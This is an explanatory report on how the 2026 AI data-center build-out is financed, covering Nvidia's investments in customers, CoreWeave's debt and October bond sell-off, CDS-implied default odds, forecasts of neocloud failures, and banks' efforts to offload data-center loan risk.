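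Nvidia argues that outside investors supply the money, that the new financing platforms are independent, and that a diverse range of customers "uses compute to create revenue". Roytburg (2026) also reported that the plan would draw largely on third-party investors and limit Nvidia's own risk.

For the $500 billion plan, this is a good answer to the accusation about Nvidia's accounting, because money from outside lenders isn't Nvidia's own money coming back as revenue. But whether the lenders will be repaid depends on whether the labs' customers pay enough for AI. There is some evidence that they do, including Anthropic's positive free cash flow in the third quarter.

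The reply is weaker where Nvidia uses its own money. In January 2026 it backed a $20 billion share sale by xAI, which was also financing chips through a lease with the investment firm Valor, according to Octus. Some of Nvidia's investment could have returned to it through xAI's spending on chips, although other investors also took part in the sale. Cloud agreements are harder to judge because they depend on why Nvidia rents the capacity. It is an ordinary customer if it needs the computing for its research, but it is helping to pay for its own sales if it rents mainly so that a neocloud can repay its chip loan. A guarantee moves no money at first, so no money is counted twice, but it can still lead to sales that wouldn't otherwise happen.

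Most of Nvidia's revenue can't come from money it invested itself. The $58.1 billion equals about 27% of its revenue in the last two quarters alone, and a smaller share of its revenue over nine months. More of its sales could depend on those investments indirectly, because customers can borrow against them. Hyperscalers, which account for more than half of Nvidia's data-center sales, can mostly pay without its help. But some of their spending depends on customers that Nvidia supports, such as OpenAI, which rents computing from Oracle.

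An analyst in Osmonbekov's November article called Nvidia "double exposed" to a slowdown. Its chip sales would fall at the same time as its stakes in customers lost value. Its guarantees could add to the losses if OpenAI couldn't pay its rent.

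## CoreWeave, other neoclouds and the warnings of mass failure

A drop in demand for computing would hurt neoclouds sooner than Nvidia, because the neoclouds have already borrowed to buy their chips. In mid-October 2026, investors sold the shares and bonds of CoreWeave, the most prominent neocloud, as doubts spread about its ability to repay its debts. The same week, the research firm Gartner forecast that 80% of neoclouds would stop operating by 2030, and Elon Musk gave a similar warning on October 25.

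### CoreWeave's debt and income

CoreWeave owed $35.6 billion at the end of June and held $5.5 billion of cash, according to the company filing that Osmonbekov cites. The balance sheet in CoreWeave's second-quarter results (2026) shows a lower debt figure, $35.1 billion, probably because accountants subtract some discounts and fees. By that measure, the company owed $21.4 billion six months earlier.

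Lenders can pursue CoreWeave itself for about $31.4 billion of the June total if the assets behind a particular loan fall short. The rest, which presumably includes the March loan backed by Meta's contracts, gives lenders a claim only on particular assets. On top of the debt, CoreWeave had $16.3 billion of operating lease liabilities, presumably mostly for data centers. That was about twice as much as at the end of 2025.

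In September CoreWeave sold $4.2 billion of convertible notes, which are bonds that investors can exchange for shares. By the end of that month it owed $46.9 billion, according to *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026). The notes and August's $2.6 billion loan account for a little over half of the quarter's increase in debt. Most of the rest probably came from older loans that CoreWeave drew on as new chips arrived.

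| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $2.58 billion | $3.66 billion |
| Operating income | −$49 million | $207 million |
| Interest cost | $640 million | $846 million |
| Net loss | $626 million | $709 million |
| Cash shortfall after capital spending | $5.7 billion | $7.5 billion |
| Debt at the end of the quarter | $35.1 billion | $46.9 billion |
| Backlog at the end of the quarter | $104 billion | $132.5 billion |

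CoreWeave's operating income covered only about 25% of its interest expense in the third quarter. But operating income is calculated after depreciation, which uses no cash in the quarter it is recorded. Before depreciation and share-based pay, CoreWeave earned $1.51 billion in the second quarter, more than twice its interest expense.

In the first half of 2026, CoreWeave spent $14.1 billion on property and equipment and repaid $5.2 billion of debt, while its operations brought in $3.7 billion. It raised $16.7 billion by borrowing and $3.0 billion by selling shares. It expects capital spending of $37 billion to $39 billion for the full year, almost three times its expected revenue of $13 billion to $13.3 billion.

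The June accounts allow a rough test of how CoreWeave would have coped without new loans. If it had stopped ordering equipment and kept earning at the second-quarter rate, over a year it would have taken in about $6 billion before depreciation, paid $2.6 billion of interest and repaid the $7.5 billion of debt due within 12 months. Its cash could have covered the shortfall of about $4 billion. But it also had $10.1 billion of unpaid bills and accrued costs, much of it probably for equipment, and customers owed it only $2.5 billion. Loans it had signed but not fully drawn could pay for some of that equipment, so CoreWeave probably wasn't about to run out of money, but it couldn't keep growing without lenders.

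### Why a backlog is not cash

CoreWeave's backlog, the revenue it expects from contracts its customers have already signed, was nearly three times its debt at the end of both June and September. The figure includes some of the company's own estimates, but these made little difference in June. Axios' *Understanding the surge in CoreWeave's stock* (2026) put remaining performance obligations, the stricter accounting measure, at $103.7 billion.

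CoreWeave can collect most of this money only after it delivers the computing power. In June, it had contracted for about 3.7 gigawatts of power, but only 1.5 gigawatts was active. It has to fill the remaining sites with chips, bought largely with borrowed money, before it can earn anything from them. If a site is late, customers may be able to pay later or leave.

Costs also take a large share of what customers pay. In the second quarter, CoreWeave kept 59 cents of each dollar of revenue before interest, tax, depreciation and share-based pay. At that margin, the September backlog would yield about $78 billion over the life of the contracts, or $31 billion after repaying the $46.9 billion of debt. Interest would take roughly another $11 billion if CoreWeave paid 8% a year, close to its recent average, and repaid the debt in equal amounts over five years.

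That leaves about $20 billion for the equipment CoreWeave still has to buy to fulfill those contracts. It expected to spend nearly twice that much on equipment and other capital in 2026 alone. The backlog can therefore cover the existing debt, but perhaps not the next round of chips as well. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because some future spending will serve customers who haven't signed yet, and CoreWeave can keep renting out chips after their first contract ends.

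The backlog is also only as reliable as the customers. *Shares of Oracle, neoclouds drop on CoreWeave debt concerns* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that much of it comes from Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI. Microsoft and Meta have large businesses besides AI, but OpenAI still depends on raising money from investors.

Customers can turn part of a backlog into cash by paying early. In the third quarter, CoreWeave received $2.1 billion of customer advances, more than its operating cash flow (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow*). In the second quarter, its prepaid revenue increased by $790 million, also more than its operating cash flow of $679 million. In November, CoreWeave expected about $9 billion more in prepayments and deposits over the following three months.

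These payments reduce how much CoreWeave has to borrow, but it must later provide the service without collecting that money again. By the end of June it had received about $9.7 billion for computing it had not yet supplied. Under standard accounting rules, such money stays in the backlog until the company provides the service, so CoreWeave had probably already received almost a tenth of the $104 billion and may have spent some of it.

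### The October sell-off

CoreWeave's bonds had been falling for several weeks when they drew wide attention. On Tuesday, October 13, the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya posted a chart on X showing that the yield on a $1.25 billion CoreWeave bond had briefly passed 15%, and Musk replied, "Yikes."

On October 14, a report showed higher US inflation than investors expected. The ten-year Treasury yield briefly rose above 5.30%, CoreWeave's bonds fell for a second day, and its shares fell 15.5%. DigitalOcean, TeraWulf and Hut 8 each lost more than 10%, and Oracle lost 8.8%. Two suppliers to neoclouds also fell, Dell by 11.3% and the chip designer AMD by 5.7%.

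CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, wrote to employees that day that a market sometimes "misunderstands and acts irrationally" when a company is building a new type of business. He also said the backlog more than covered all of CoreWeave's debt obligations. That is a better answer to concerns about the company's existing debt than to concerns about the equipment it still needed to finance.

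The bonds kept falling on October 15, when the yield on CoreWeave's April bond passed 16%, according to Reuters' *CoreWeave shares, bonds slide further as AI debt fears mount* (2026). That was more than 10 percentage points above Treasuries, a gap at which investors often call a bond distressed. Shares in Nebius, Applied Digital and Iren also fell, by 3.2% to 5%. CoreWeave's shares dropped before the market opened but ended the day up 5.9%.

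The recovery didn't last. By that day's close, the shares had fallen about a fifth since the start of the month, according to KSL's *CoreWeave shares, bonds headed for steep weekly losses as AI borrowing concerns*. trend's *CoreWeave übertrifft Umsatzprognosen deutlich* (2026) put the loss for all of October at more than 40%. The shares must therefore have fallen by at least another quarter after the most dramatic week.

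The viral chart may have alarmed shareholders, but it probably didn't cause the bonds to fall, since it only showed a price at which they were already trading. Inflation is a better explanation for the timing. Phillips and Peck (2026), in *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market*, found the immediate cause hard to identify but suggested that rising interest rates may have contributed. The investment research firm BCA Research called CoreWeave's business "a highly indebted play on future data center demand", and that debt makes the company more sensitive to interest rates than most technology companies.

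Investors had already seen much of the evidence about CoreWeave's finances. In August, its shares rose 19% after it reported the same $104 billion backlog and a loss more than double the year-earlier figure. Since then, it had sold another $4.2 billion of notes, and interest rates had risen. John Atkins of PitchBook, a financial data company, said investors disliked speculative borrowing that companies would have to refinance at very high rates. Because CoreWeave could not pay for its chips from its own income, its prospects depended much more on borrowing costs than they otherwise would have.

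### How CDS prices implied a 60% chance of default

The price of a CDS on CoreWeave reached about 1,000 basis points that week, according to Reuters. A later Reuters report, reproduced in Slashdot's *CoreWeave's Debt Stress Tests Private Credit's AI Financing Boom* (2026), put it at about 1,200. News reports said these prices implied a more than 60% chance that CoreWeave would default within five years.

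The calculation starts with how often a seller of protection could afford a default. Suppose an investor sells protection on $10 million of debt at 1,100 basis points, and so collects $1.1 million a year. The usual assumption is that creditors recover 40% of what a company owes them after a default. The seller would then have to pay the other 60%, or $6 million. Ignoring smaller adjustments, the seller breaks even if the yearly default rate is 1.1 divided by 6, or about 18.3%. The general formula is

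annual default intensity ≈ CDS spread / (1 − recovery rate)

The intensity is the rate of default at any moment, given that the company has survived until then. If it stays the same for *T* years, the chance of default during that time is

1 − e^(−intensity × *T*)

At a default rate of 18.3% a year, the chance of default within five years is 1 − e^(−0.917), or about 60%. The chance in the first year alone is about 17%. Multiplying that by five would overstate the five-year chance, because a company that defaults in the first year can't default again in the second.

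The result depends heavily on the assumed recovery rate:

| CDS spread | 20% recovery | 40% recovery | 60% recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 basis points | 46% | 57% | 71% |
| 1,100 basis points | 50% | 60% | 75% |
| 1,200 basis points | 53% | 63% | 78% |

A higher recovery rate raises the implied chance of default because each default costs the seller less, so defaults must be more frequent to justify the same price. Reuters reported a nearly 63% chance of default alongside the price of 1,000 basis points. At the usual 40% recovery rate, 63% fits a price of 1,200 basis points better. The two prices may come from different times or data providers.

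These percentages probably overstate how often investors expect a company like CoreWeave to default. Sellers of protection want to earn a profit on average, especially since defaults tend to happen when their other investments are also losing money. Banks and bondholders who need protection quickly may also pay more than the expected loss. If half of the 1,100 basis points compensates sellers for taking the risk and the other half covers expected losses, the same formula gives a 37% chance of default over five years.

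The 40% recovery rate may also be too high. A CDS normally covers a company's unsecured debt, but many of CoreWeave's chips secure other loans, whose lenders would get paid first. If unsecured creditors recovered only 20%, the implied chance of default at 1,100 basis points would fall from 60% to 50%, but they would lose more in a default. Neither adjustment makes the debt look safe. CDS prices had implied about a 30% chance a year earlier, so investors had become much more worried even if the 30% and 60% figures were both too high.

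### Musk's warning about more than 200 neoclouds

Musk wrote on October 25 that more than 200 neoclouds could face "guppy-level death and consolidation". He said this was because debt markets had "almost entirely shut off" money in the previous few weeks for companies without substantial revenue outside AI data centers, as Wheatley (2026) reported in *Elon Musk predicts neocloud shakeout as credit for AI infrastructure dries up*.

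The warning therefore rests mainly on a claim about lenders. The October figures for junk bonds and leveraged loans give that claim some support, since Volta's $5 billion loan was the only new AI deal in those markets. But the loan also counts against it, because Volta was a new company whose known income came from one AI lab, and it still found lenders at about 12%. James Martin, a credit strategist at the Japanese bank SMBC, said "there is still a price" at which investors would lend to projects further from completion.

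Even neoclouds that can't afford to pay 12% could often survive for a while without new loans. If a company has already installed its chips and its customers pay on time, it can stop expanding and use the income to repay its lenders. A neocloud with half-built sites or large repayments due soon would run out of cash much sooner.

Musk also had an interest in how investors saw neoclouds. SpaceX rents chips to Anthropic and Google, so it competes with neoclouds for customers, as well as for chips and loans. If weaker rivals run out of money, SpaceX could win their customers or buy their equipment cheaply. In the post, he set SpaceX apart by citing its investment-grade rating, its income from outside AI and the $40 billion of debt for chips that it had already closed. The claim about lenders could still be true, but Musk is a poor source for how many companies will fail.

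### Gartner's forecast for 2030

On October 14, Gartner forecast that cost pressure and the lack of a distinctive business would force 80% of neoclouds to stop operating by 2030. It expected AI providers to spend nearly $1 trillion on infrastructure in 2026 and another $6 trillion from 2027 to 2030. It calculated that data-center owners need $8.6 trillion of revenue to cover capital spending and financing, but forecast only $3.6 trillion of related AI revenue from companies and consumers.

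By that estimate, revenue would cover about 42% of the required $8.6 trillion. If the spending and revenue figures cover the same years, about $1.6 trillion of that amount would be financing costs, so even free financing would close less than a third of the shortfall. Gartner also warned that more than $3.5 trillion of infrastructure spending could face impairment, meaning owners would have to reduce the value of the equipment in their accounts.

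The shortfall is a reason to expect trouble, but it doesn't determine how many neoclouds will fail. It covers the whole AI industry, including hyperscalers that can absorb losses with income from other businesses. Companies can also reduce the revenue they need by canceling planned projects if revenue disappoints, and more neoclouds could survive if they cancel early. Deriving the 80% figure from the shortfall requires further assumptions about which owners bear the losses and which neoclouds can find other customers or buyers.

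Gartner's percentage is also a share of companies, whereas lenders' losses depend on how much the failed companies owe. Suppose there are 100 neoclouds and the largest 20 owe 90% of the debt. If the other 80 shut down, Gartner's forecast would be exactly right, but the survivors would still owe 90% of the debt. Lenders would lose far more if one company the size of CoreWeave failed than if dozens of small ones did.

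There is also no agreed list of neoclouds against which to check either warning. Reuters called Applied Digital a rival of CoreWeave, but Applied Digital also builds data centers and leases them to CoreWeave. Deutscher grouped TeraWulf with the neoclouds, but TeraWulf's bonds paid for a site that another neocloud would rent. A company can also stop operating because a stronger one buys it, and its lenders might then recover everything.

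### Whether lenders can tell neoclouds apart

CoreWeave answered the warnings by saying that the AI cloud market "is not a monolith". A spokesperson told Osmonbekov that lenders distinguish speculative projects from companies with good technology, contracts and customers who can pay. But Luis Alvarado of the Wells Fargo Investment Institute called CoreWeave's balance sheet "relatively bad" compared with those of other neoclouds.

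CoreWeave's results on November 10 supported part of the company's answer. Revenue was 168% higher than a year earlier, and the company raised its forecast for the year. Its shares then rose more than 7%. Finance chief Nitin Agrawal said CoreWeave did not plan to sell more unsecured debt at the parent company through 2027 at current yields. The company had also set up a program to sell up to 35 million new shares, equal to about 6% of the average number outstanding in the second quarter.

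CoreWeave planned to back its next loan with customer contracts and expected an investment-grade rating. Early talks pointed to a yield of 7% to 7.5%, about half the yield on its junk bonds. CoreWeave priced this kind of loan in early December, when it borrowed $4.3 billion against its contract with Meta.

That loan contradicts a literal reading of Musk's claim, because CoreWeave has little revenue outside AI data centers. But the loan is better evidence that lenders trust Meta to pay than that they consider CoreWeave much safer than its rivals.

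Other neoclouds also depend on outside support. Volta relies on Anthropic's six-year contract and has no long record of running data centers. Google has promised to cover Fluidstack's rent on some sites. CoreWeave has more customers than Volta, so losing one might hurt it less, but it also has large older debts. A lender to Volta mainly has to judge whether Anthropic will keep paying, while an unsecured lender to CoreWeave has to judge the whole company.

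Stock investors did not distinguish very carefully between neoclouds in October. DigitalOcean depends less on AI than CoreWeave does because it also sells ordinary cloud services to smaller businesses, yet its shares lost more than 10% on October 14. By October 16, Nebius shares were heading for their steepest weekly fall in two months. Such selling can make it harder for a healthy neocloud to raise money, because at a lower share price it has to sell a larger stake in the company to raise the same amount.

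Neoclouds that aren't yet public can have the same problem. Phillips and Peck reported that Firmus, an Australian data-center operator backed by Nvidia, had delayed its stock-market listing, one of several such delays. They took the delays as a sign that investors were uncomfortable with some valuations. Until a neocloud raises its own share of the cost of new chips, it may be unable to borrow the rest. A delay of a few months may do little harm, but a company that has already ordered the chips may have to find the money elsewhere or accept worse terms from its lenders.

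Choosing stronger neoclouds also doesn't fully protect lenders if those companies all depend on the same few customers. The investment firm Carlyle estimates that private credit could provide about $1 trillion for AI infrastructure, but warns that aggressive lending could concentrate risk as it did in loans to software companies. It advises lenders to set exposure limits before the build-out grows further. A fund that lends to Volta and also finances chips for another neocloud's contract with Anthropic could lose money on both loans if Anthropic stopped paying.

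## How banks pass on loan risk, and why it became harder

Banks face the same concentration of risk on a larger scale, because they often promise a developer billions of dollars before they know who will share the loan. In November 2025, about 20 banks agreed to lend roughly $18 billion for Project Jupiter, the New Mexico campus that Oracle will lease. Ten months later, they were offering pieces of the loan at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar, and sales had stalled, according to 高 in *甲骨文180亿AI贷款折价滞销，AI融资链压力浮现*.

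### From one bank's promise to many lenders

A bank that underwrites a loan guarantees the borrower the whole amount, whether or not other lenders join. The borrower can sign construction contracts straight away, and the bank earns a fee for bearing the risk that it can't sell the loan. If the banks promise only to try to find other lenders, as they did with most of Volta's loan, the borrower bears the risk that too few will join.

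Banks usually share out a large loan in two rounds. The lead banks first bring in other banks, which each commit to a share, and the group then sells smaller pieces to credit funds, insurers and more banks. SMBC, BNP Paribas, Goldman Sachs and MUFG led the $18 billion loan for Project Jupiter, according to Bloomberg's *Banks Lend $18 Billion for Oracle-Tied Data Center in New Mexico* (2025). If the 20 or so banks in the first round had taken equal shares, each would have committed about $900 million.

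Construction loans are awkward to sell on because the developer draws the money over about two years. Early buyers must keep cash ready for later payments and earn little on it in the meantime. When too few buyers come forward, the banks can cut the price or keep more of the loan than they wanted. The Project Jupiter banks lowered the price and still held more Oracle-related debt than they had planned, 高 wrote, citing the Financial Times.

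### Limits, capital and a $10 billion loan

The international Basel rules generally cap a bank's exposure to one borrower, or to a group of connected borrowers, at 25% of its Tier 1 capital, which is mostly shareholders' money. Banks set their own limits well below that and also limit how much they lend to one industry. Separate SPVs can make a bank's lending look more varied than it is. If a bank lends to three SPVs and Oracle leases all three sites, all three loans depend on Oracle's rent payments.

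Banks also have to fund part of each loan with capital, so that losses fall on shareholders before depositors. In the hypothetical example below, a bank with $60 billion of Tier 1 capital underwrites a $10 billion construction loan alone, and the developer has drawn the full amount. The bank holds capital equal to 12% of what it lends. It wants to keep $1 billion of the loan, and its internal limit is $2 billion per project.

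| | Sale goes as planned | Buyers hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Sold to other lenders | $9 billion | $6 billion |
| Left with the bank | $1 billion | $4 billion |
| Capital the bank needs | $120 million | $480 million |
| Position against the $2 billion limit | $1 billion below | $2 billion above |

The $4 billion is far below the legal cap of $15 billion, but the bank can't lend more to this project, and the extra $360 million of capital could have supported another $3 billion of loans elsewhere. Under the Basel rules, many projects also count as riskier until they start operating. A project under construction can carry a 130% risk weight, which would require the bank to hold $624 million of capital.

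Internal limits seem to have mattered more than the legal cap. The Decoder's *Building AI data centers is becoming a stress test for banks*, summarizing a Financial Times report from May 2026, reports that some banks were reaching their own limits on concentrated lending. Matthew Moniot, who helps run credit risk sharing at the investment firm Man Group, said of loans this large that "banks very quickly start choking", according to Tech Newsday's *Banks look to offload AI data centre debt* (2026). Other banks are normally the easiest buyers to find, but if they are all close to their limits on the same industry, the lead banks have to look for other kinds of buyers.

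### Selling at a discount

A bank passes on loan risk most completely by selling all or part of the loan. The buyer takes on all the risk of the part it buys, and the bank takes a loss if the price is below par.

Suppose the bank in the example earned a 1.5% fee, or $150 million, for underwriting the loan and now wants to sell the unplanned $3 billion. At 95 cents on the dollar, the loss on the sale equals the fee. At 90 cents, the bank loses $300 million but frees the $360 million of capital it had to hold against that part of the loan, so it has $60 million more spare capital than before the sale. Below 88 cents, the loss is larger than the capital freed. If the bank can deduct the loss at a 25% tax rate, the break-even price falls to 84 cents.

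HSBC sold a $300 million position in debt for an Oracle-linked Stargate data center for about 85 cents on the dollar, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan, Citi Seek Investors for AI Loan Credit-Risk Transfers*. That is about $45 million less than face value. Freeing capital is a weak reason to sell at that price. HSBC may have wanted to lend less to Oracle's projects, or it may have feared a lower price later. It may also have already written the loan down, in which case the sale cost it little.

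A loan can sell at a discount even when buyers don't expect a default. Many of these loans date from 2025, when lenders accepted lower margins. Suppose a loan pays 2.5 points over a benchmark of 4.5%, and a buyer can now get 5.5 points over it on a similar loan. If the old loan has four years left and all the principal is due at the end, the buyer will pay only about 90.5 cents on the dollar, even if it is sure of being repaid. A price in the low 90s could therefore reflect little more than the rise in borrowing costs. At 85 cents, the same buyer would earn about 11.9% a year, almost 2 points more than the 10% available on the similar loan, so worry about the project is more likely to be part of the explanation.

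Banks have looked beyond the usual buyers of their loans. Lenders to Oracle's construction projects have offered stakes in the debt to private credit funds that specialize in commercial property, according to PERE Credit's *Real estate private credit gets its chance*. Banks can also have the whole debt refinanced with bonds. In August, a group led by Morgan Stanley planned to do this with $15 billion of loans for a Texas campus as soon as the developer had drawn the money, according to *Bankernas AI-larm* (Colliander, 2026). Anthropic is the tenant and Google backs the project. If the bonds sell, the banks are repaid without having to sell the loans at a discount, though the borrower may have to pay more.

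### Keeping the loan and passing on the risk

In an SRT, the bank keeps the loan and pays investors to bear part of the losses. It usually sells them credit-linked notes, which are bonds whose principal shrinks if the bank's loans lose money. The bank in the example could sell $450 million of notes to cover losses of up to 15% on its unwanted $3 billion. Investors pay the $450 million upfront, so the bank doesn't have to collect from them later. If they want 10% a year on top of the benchmark rate, the protection costs the bank $45 million of the $75 million it earns each year from its 2.5-point margin on the $3 billion.

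If the $3 billion loses 10% of its value in a default, the investors bear the whole $300 million. If it loses 30%, they lose their $450 million and the bank loses the other $450 million. The bank also needs less capital if its regulator agrees that enough of the risk has moved to the investors.

SRTs normally cover loans to many unrelated borrowers, so investors can expect a few defaults and price them in. Data-center loans lack that spread of borrowers. Frank Benhamou, a portfolio manager at the investment firm Cheyne Capital, told the Financial Times that there are few operators, the loans are very concentrated and construction can go wrong, so "you expect to be paid a bit more for it". Banks can make a deal easier to sell by mixing in other loans. EconoTimes reported that the Spanish bank BBVA has discussed an SRT on about €2 billion of project loans, of which data centers may make up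 a quarter. Investors would still be exposed to data centers, but much less than if the deal covered a single campus.

Credit insurance also leaves the loan with the bank. An insurer promises to pay most of the loss if the borrower defaults, in return for a yearly premium. The bank bears the rest of the loss, and it depends on the insurer being able to pay and not disputing the claim. In a 2023 survey by two trade associations, credit and political risk insurance ranked second among the market tools lenders use to reduce credit risk, according to the insurance broker WTW.

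WTW (2025) counted 75 insurers in its March 2025 survey, up from 67 a year earlier, but each one limits how much it will cover on a single deal. If the limit averaged $50 million, all 75 together could insure $3.75 billion of one loan, and they would have less room for the next loan that depended on the same tenant. The survey predates the largest AI loans, so it is little guide to how much room insurers have left. By April 2026, *AI data centres put insurers’ capacity and credit risk under stress test* (Recamara, 2026) was describing the combination of short-lived chips and long loans as a test of the whole insurance industry.

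Banks can also buy CDS, but usually on the tenant, because nobody trades CDS on a newly created SPV. If a campus never gets its permits but Oracle stays solvent, a CDS on Oracle pays nothing, even if the loan falls to 60 cents on the dollar. This hedge works best when the lease is strict, because the tenant's failure is then the lenders' main risk.

The costs below are illustrative and apply to the same $3 billion. Actual prices vary a lot from deal to deal.

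| Way out | Who takes the risk | What the bank pays | What risk the bank keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale at 90 cents | the buyer | $300 million at once | none on the part it sells |
| SRT on the first 15% of losses | credit funds, insurers and other investors | $45 million a year | losses above $450 million |
| Insurance on 90% of the loan, at 1% a year | insurers | $27 million a year | a tenth of the loan, and any claim the insurer fails to pay |
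| CDS on the tenant, at 2% a year | sellers of CDS | $60 million a year | problems at the site that don't bankrupt the tenant |

A bank that expects to hold the loan for only two years might prefer paying $90 million for an SRT to losing $300 million in a sale, although only the sale gives it cash to lend again.

### The $38 billion that took months to sell

The largest test so far of banks' ability to pass on loan risk began in 2025, when JPMorgan and MUFG led about $38 billion of construction loans for two sites that Oracle leases, Project Frontier in Texas and Project Lighthouse in Wisconsin. According to Tech Newsday's summary of a Financial Times report, by early May 2026 the banks had spent more than six months trying to spread the debt among other lenders, and some had reportedly tried to sell their pieces at a discount to non-bank investors. By then, JPMorgan, Morgan Stanley and SMBC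 were looking into private sales or significant risk transfers (SRTs).

Size explains much of the delay. Together with Project Jupiter, the two sites raised more than $56 billion in about a year, and every lender was relying on Oracle. Oracle's credit was also weakening, and in July S&P reportedly cut its rating to one step above junk. Local opposition to data centers gave buyers another reason to hesitate. Maine's legislature voted in April to ban new data centers of 20 megawatts or more until November 2027, although The Decoder notes that the governor vetoed the bill.

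By mid-November, loans for the Texas and Wisconsin sites were still quoted above 90 cents on the dollar, while bankers expected pieces of the Project Jupiter loan to sell for about 85, according to 星島日報's *銀行甩賣AI數據中心債務* (2026), which drew on another Financial Times report. That was about five cents below the Jupiter loan's mid-September price. In between, Oracle sent its notice over the power delays and the site's permit ran into trouble. Most of the 15-cent discount arose before the notice became public, since the loan was already at 89 to 91 cents the week before.

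These prices come from very few trades. Société Générale was trying to sell about $300 million of debt on the Texas and Wisconsin projects. The Dutch bank ING was reportedly auctioning about $500 million of loans, only $25 million of them for Project Jupiter, according to *A Wall Street Mystery Seller Is Now Trying to Dump $500 Million* (Ehsan, 2026). Including HSBC's $300 million, the pieces known to be linked to Oracle's sites total about 1% of the $56 billion. A bank trying to sell billions at once might get a lower price.

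ING also used an unusual method, offering a dozen loans together and asking for sealed bids by November 19. Banks normally sell such loans quietly and one at a time. People familiar with the sales told the Financial Times that the banks were managing their portfolios, not getting rid of bad loans. That fits the mix of loans ING chose, most of which had no tie to Stargate, and nobody has said that any of them was impaired. Banks also like to tidy their balance sheets before the end of the year. However, sellers have an incentive to describe a sale this way, and 星島日報 adds that some hurried because they feared stricter rules on data centers after the US midterm elections.

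SRTs have moved more slowly than sales. Morgan Stanley was holding early talks in December 2025, when Fortune (2025) called SRTs on data-center loans a nascent part of the market. In September 2026, HSBC was in preliminary talks about one covering more than $1 billion of loans, according to 观点网's *汇丰拟就逾10亿美元数据中心相关贷款筹划风险转移交易* (2026). JPMorgan and Citi were looking for investors in late November. After a year, public reports still mostly describe talks. Investors and banks may disagree about the price, since a bank would do better to make a smaller loan than to overpay for protection.

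### What banks became less willing to lend

Two people told The Information that Société Générale, SMBC and MUFG had become more careful about data-center loans by early October, 董 reported. But no major deal had been withdrawn. All three banks had helped lead large Stargate financings, including $7.1 billion of debt that Société Générale led for the program's first site.

The heads of the largest US banks were still optimistic in public. On October 14, Citi's chief executive, Jane Fraser, said the bank saw no slowdown in AI investment because "there's simply not enough compute". Goldman's David Solomon was more guarded, telling analysts that nobody knew how demand for capital and computing would develop, according to Reuters' *As Wall Street banks finance and adopt AI, risks mount* (2026). Both banks earn fees from AI deals, so Solomon's caution is more informative than Fraser's optimism.

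By November 9, some banks that had been competing for AI deals a few weeks earlier were reluctant to finance more of them, even with guarantees from the best-known technology companies, according to Reuters' *Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff* (2026). Two sources mentioned deals backed by Google and Anthropic and said the change had come within days. Lenders were also testing whether projects could survive a recession and reading the contracts closely to see when a customer could cut its payments or leave.

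A guarantee makes a loss on a loan less likely, but it doesn't increase the amount a bank can lend under its limits. Each loan that Google guarantees adds to the bank's exposure to Google, however safe Google is. Chris Poggi, a finance partner at the law firm Ropes & Gray, said that debt investors' books were full and that they were deciding whether they had done enough for the year. If Poggi is right, some of them may lend again in January, when many set new annual budgets.

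The timing suggests that fear also played a part. The Nasdaq-100 fell 6.3% on November 5, two trading days before the Reuters article appeared. Such sudden reluctance can fade quickly. Three weeks after the article, MUFG, one of the banks that had reportedly become more careful, was marketing CoreWeave's loan backed by its contract with Meta. MUFG seems to have become choosier about data-center loans but still willing to arrange them.

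Banks were also willing to lend to other borrowers, but they wanted collateral or extra conditions. The neocloud Nebius considered a junk bond in September. In October it dropped the idea and obtained a $3.5 billion secured loan from Citi. JPMorgan and Citi are taking part in a $6.6 billion loan to Bridge Data Centres, owned by the investment firm Bain. According to *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan* (Dina, 2026), they added terms on US chip-export rules, presumably because a data center that can't obtain advanced chips would earn less.

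### Slower lending or threatened banks

At these prices, the banks could lose roughly $6.5 billion at most on the $56 billion of loans to the three Oracle projects. This assumes the Texas and Wisconsin loans are worth at least 90 cents on the dollar and the New Mexico loan at least 85. Dozens of banks would share the loss. Split equally among 30 of them, it would be about $217 million each, though a bank that keeps its loan and is repaid in full would lose nothing. The lead banks hold more than an equal share, but the loss would reduce their quarterly profit without threatening their survival.

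At the end of September, JPMorgan had $29 billion of loans in the property category that includes data centers, or 12% of its commercial property lending, up from 8% three years earlier, according to Reuters. If every loan in that category lost 15% of its value, the bank would lose about $4.4 billion, or less than 2% of its commercial property loans. The category also includes other kinds of buildings, but it may leave out loans to neoclouds and to companies such as Oracle, so JPMorgan's total exposure to AI could be larger.

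The evidence so far points to slower and more selective lending. In the example, the bank left with $4 billion of its loan unsold can absorb a $300 million loss, but it will hesitate to underwrite another $10 billion loan until it has sold more of the last one. It may instead offer $3 billion and ask the developer to find other lenders for the rest. Developers then wait longer for their money, or turn to bond investors and private funds that charge more. JPMorgan and Citi likewise want SRTs to make room for new AI loans.

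A default by a shared tenant would be much more serious than the current discounts. Suppose a bank holds $1 billion of loans on each of three sites that Oracle leases. If one site fails because it can't get power and lenders recover 60 cents on the dollar, the bank loses $400 million. If Oracle stopped paying rent, all three loans could default together. The bank could then lose $1.2 billion at the same recovery rate, while other banks were also seeking tenants for similar buildings.

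## How much of the risk rests on the largest technology companies

Bond funds and insurers have a similar problem to the banks, because a few companies, such as Meta, Google and Oracle, back many borrowers' debt. In late October 2026, Tucker Roberts, a credit analyst at the trading firm Citadel Securities, argued that this could limit how much investors will lend. He said borrowers may still find investment-grade companies to back their debt, but may struggle to find buyers who want more exposure to the same few companies.

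Roberts described a limit that lenders could reach as AI companies try to borrow trillions of dollars more over the next few years. Neoclouds will need much of that money, and Roberts expected most of their future debt to depend on support from technology companies that have to borrow heavily themselves. 金融界 made clear that Citadel Securities did not forecast an imminent credit crunch.

Suppose a $50 billion fund limits its holdings of any one company's debt to 2%, or $1 billion, and already owns $700 million of Meta's bonds. If the fund counts a data center that relies on Meta's rent as Meta risk, it can buy only $300 million of that project's debt, however safe Meta is. If it counts the debt only against the SPV, it can buy more, but its exposure to Meta would then exceed what the limit was meant to allow.

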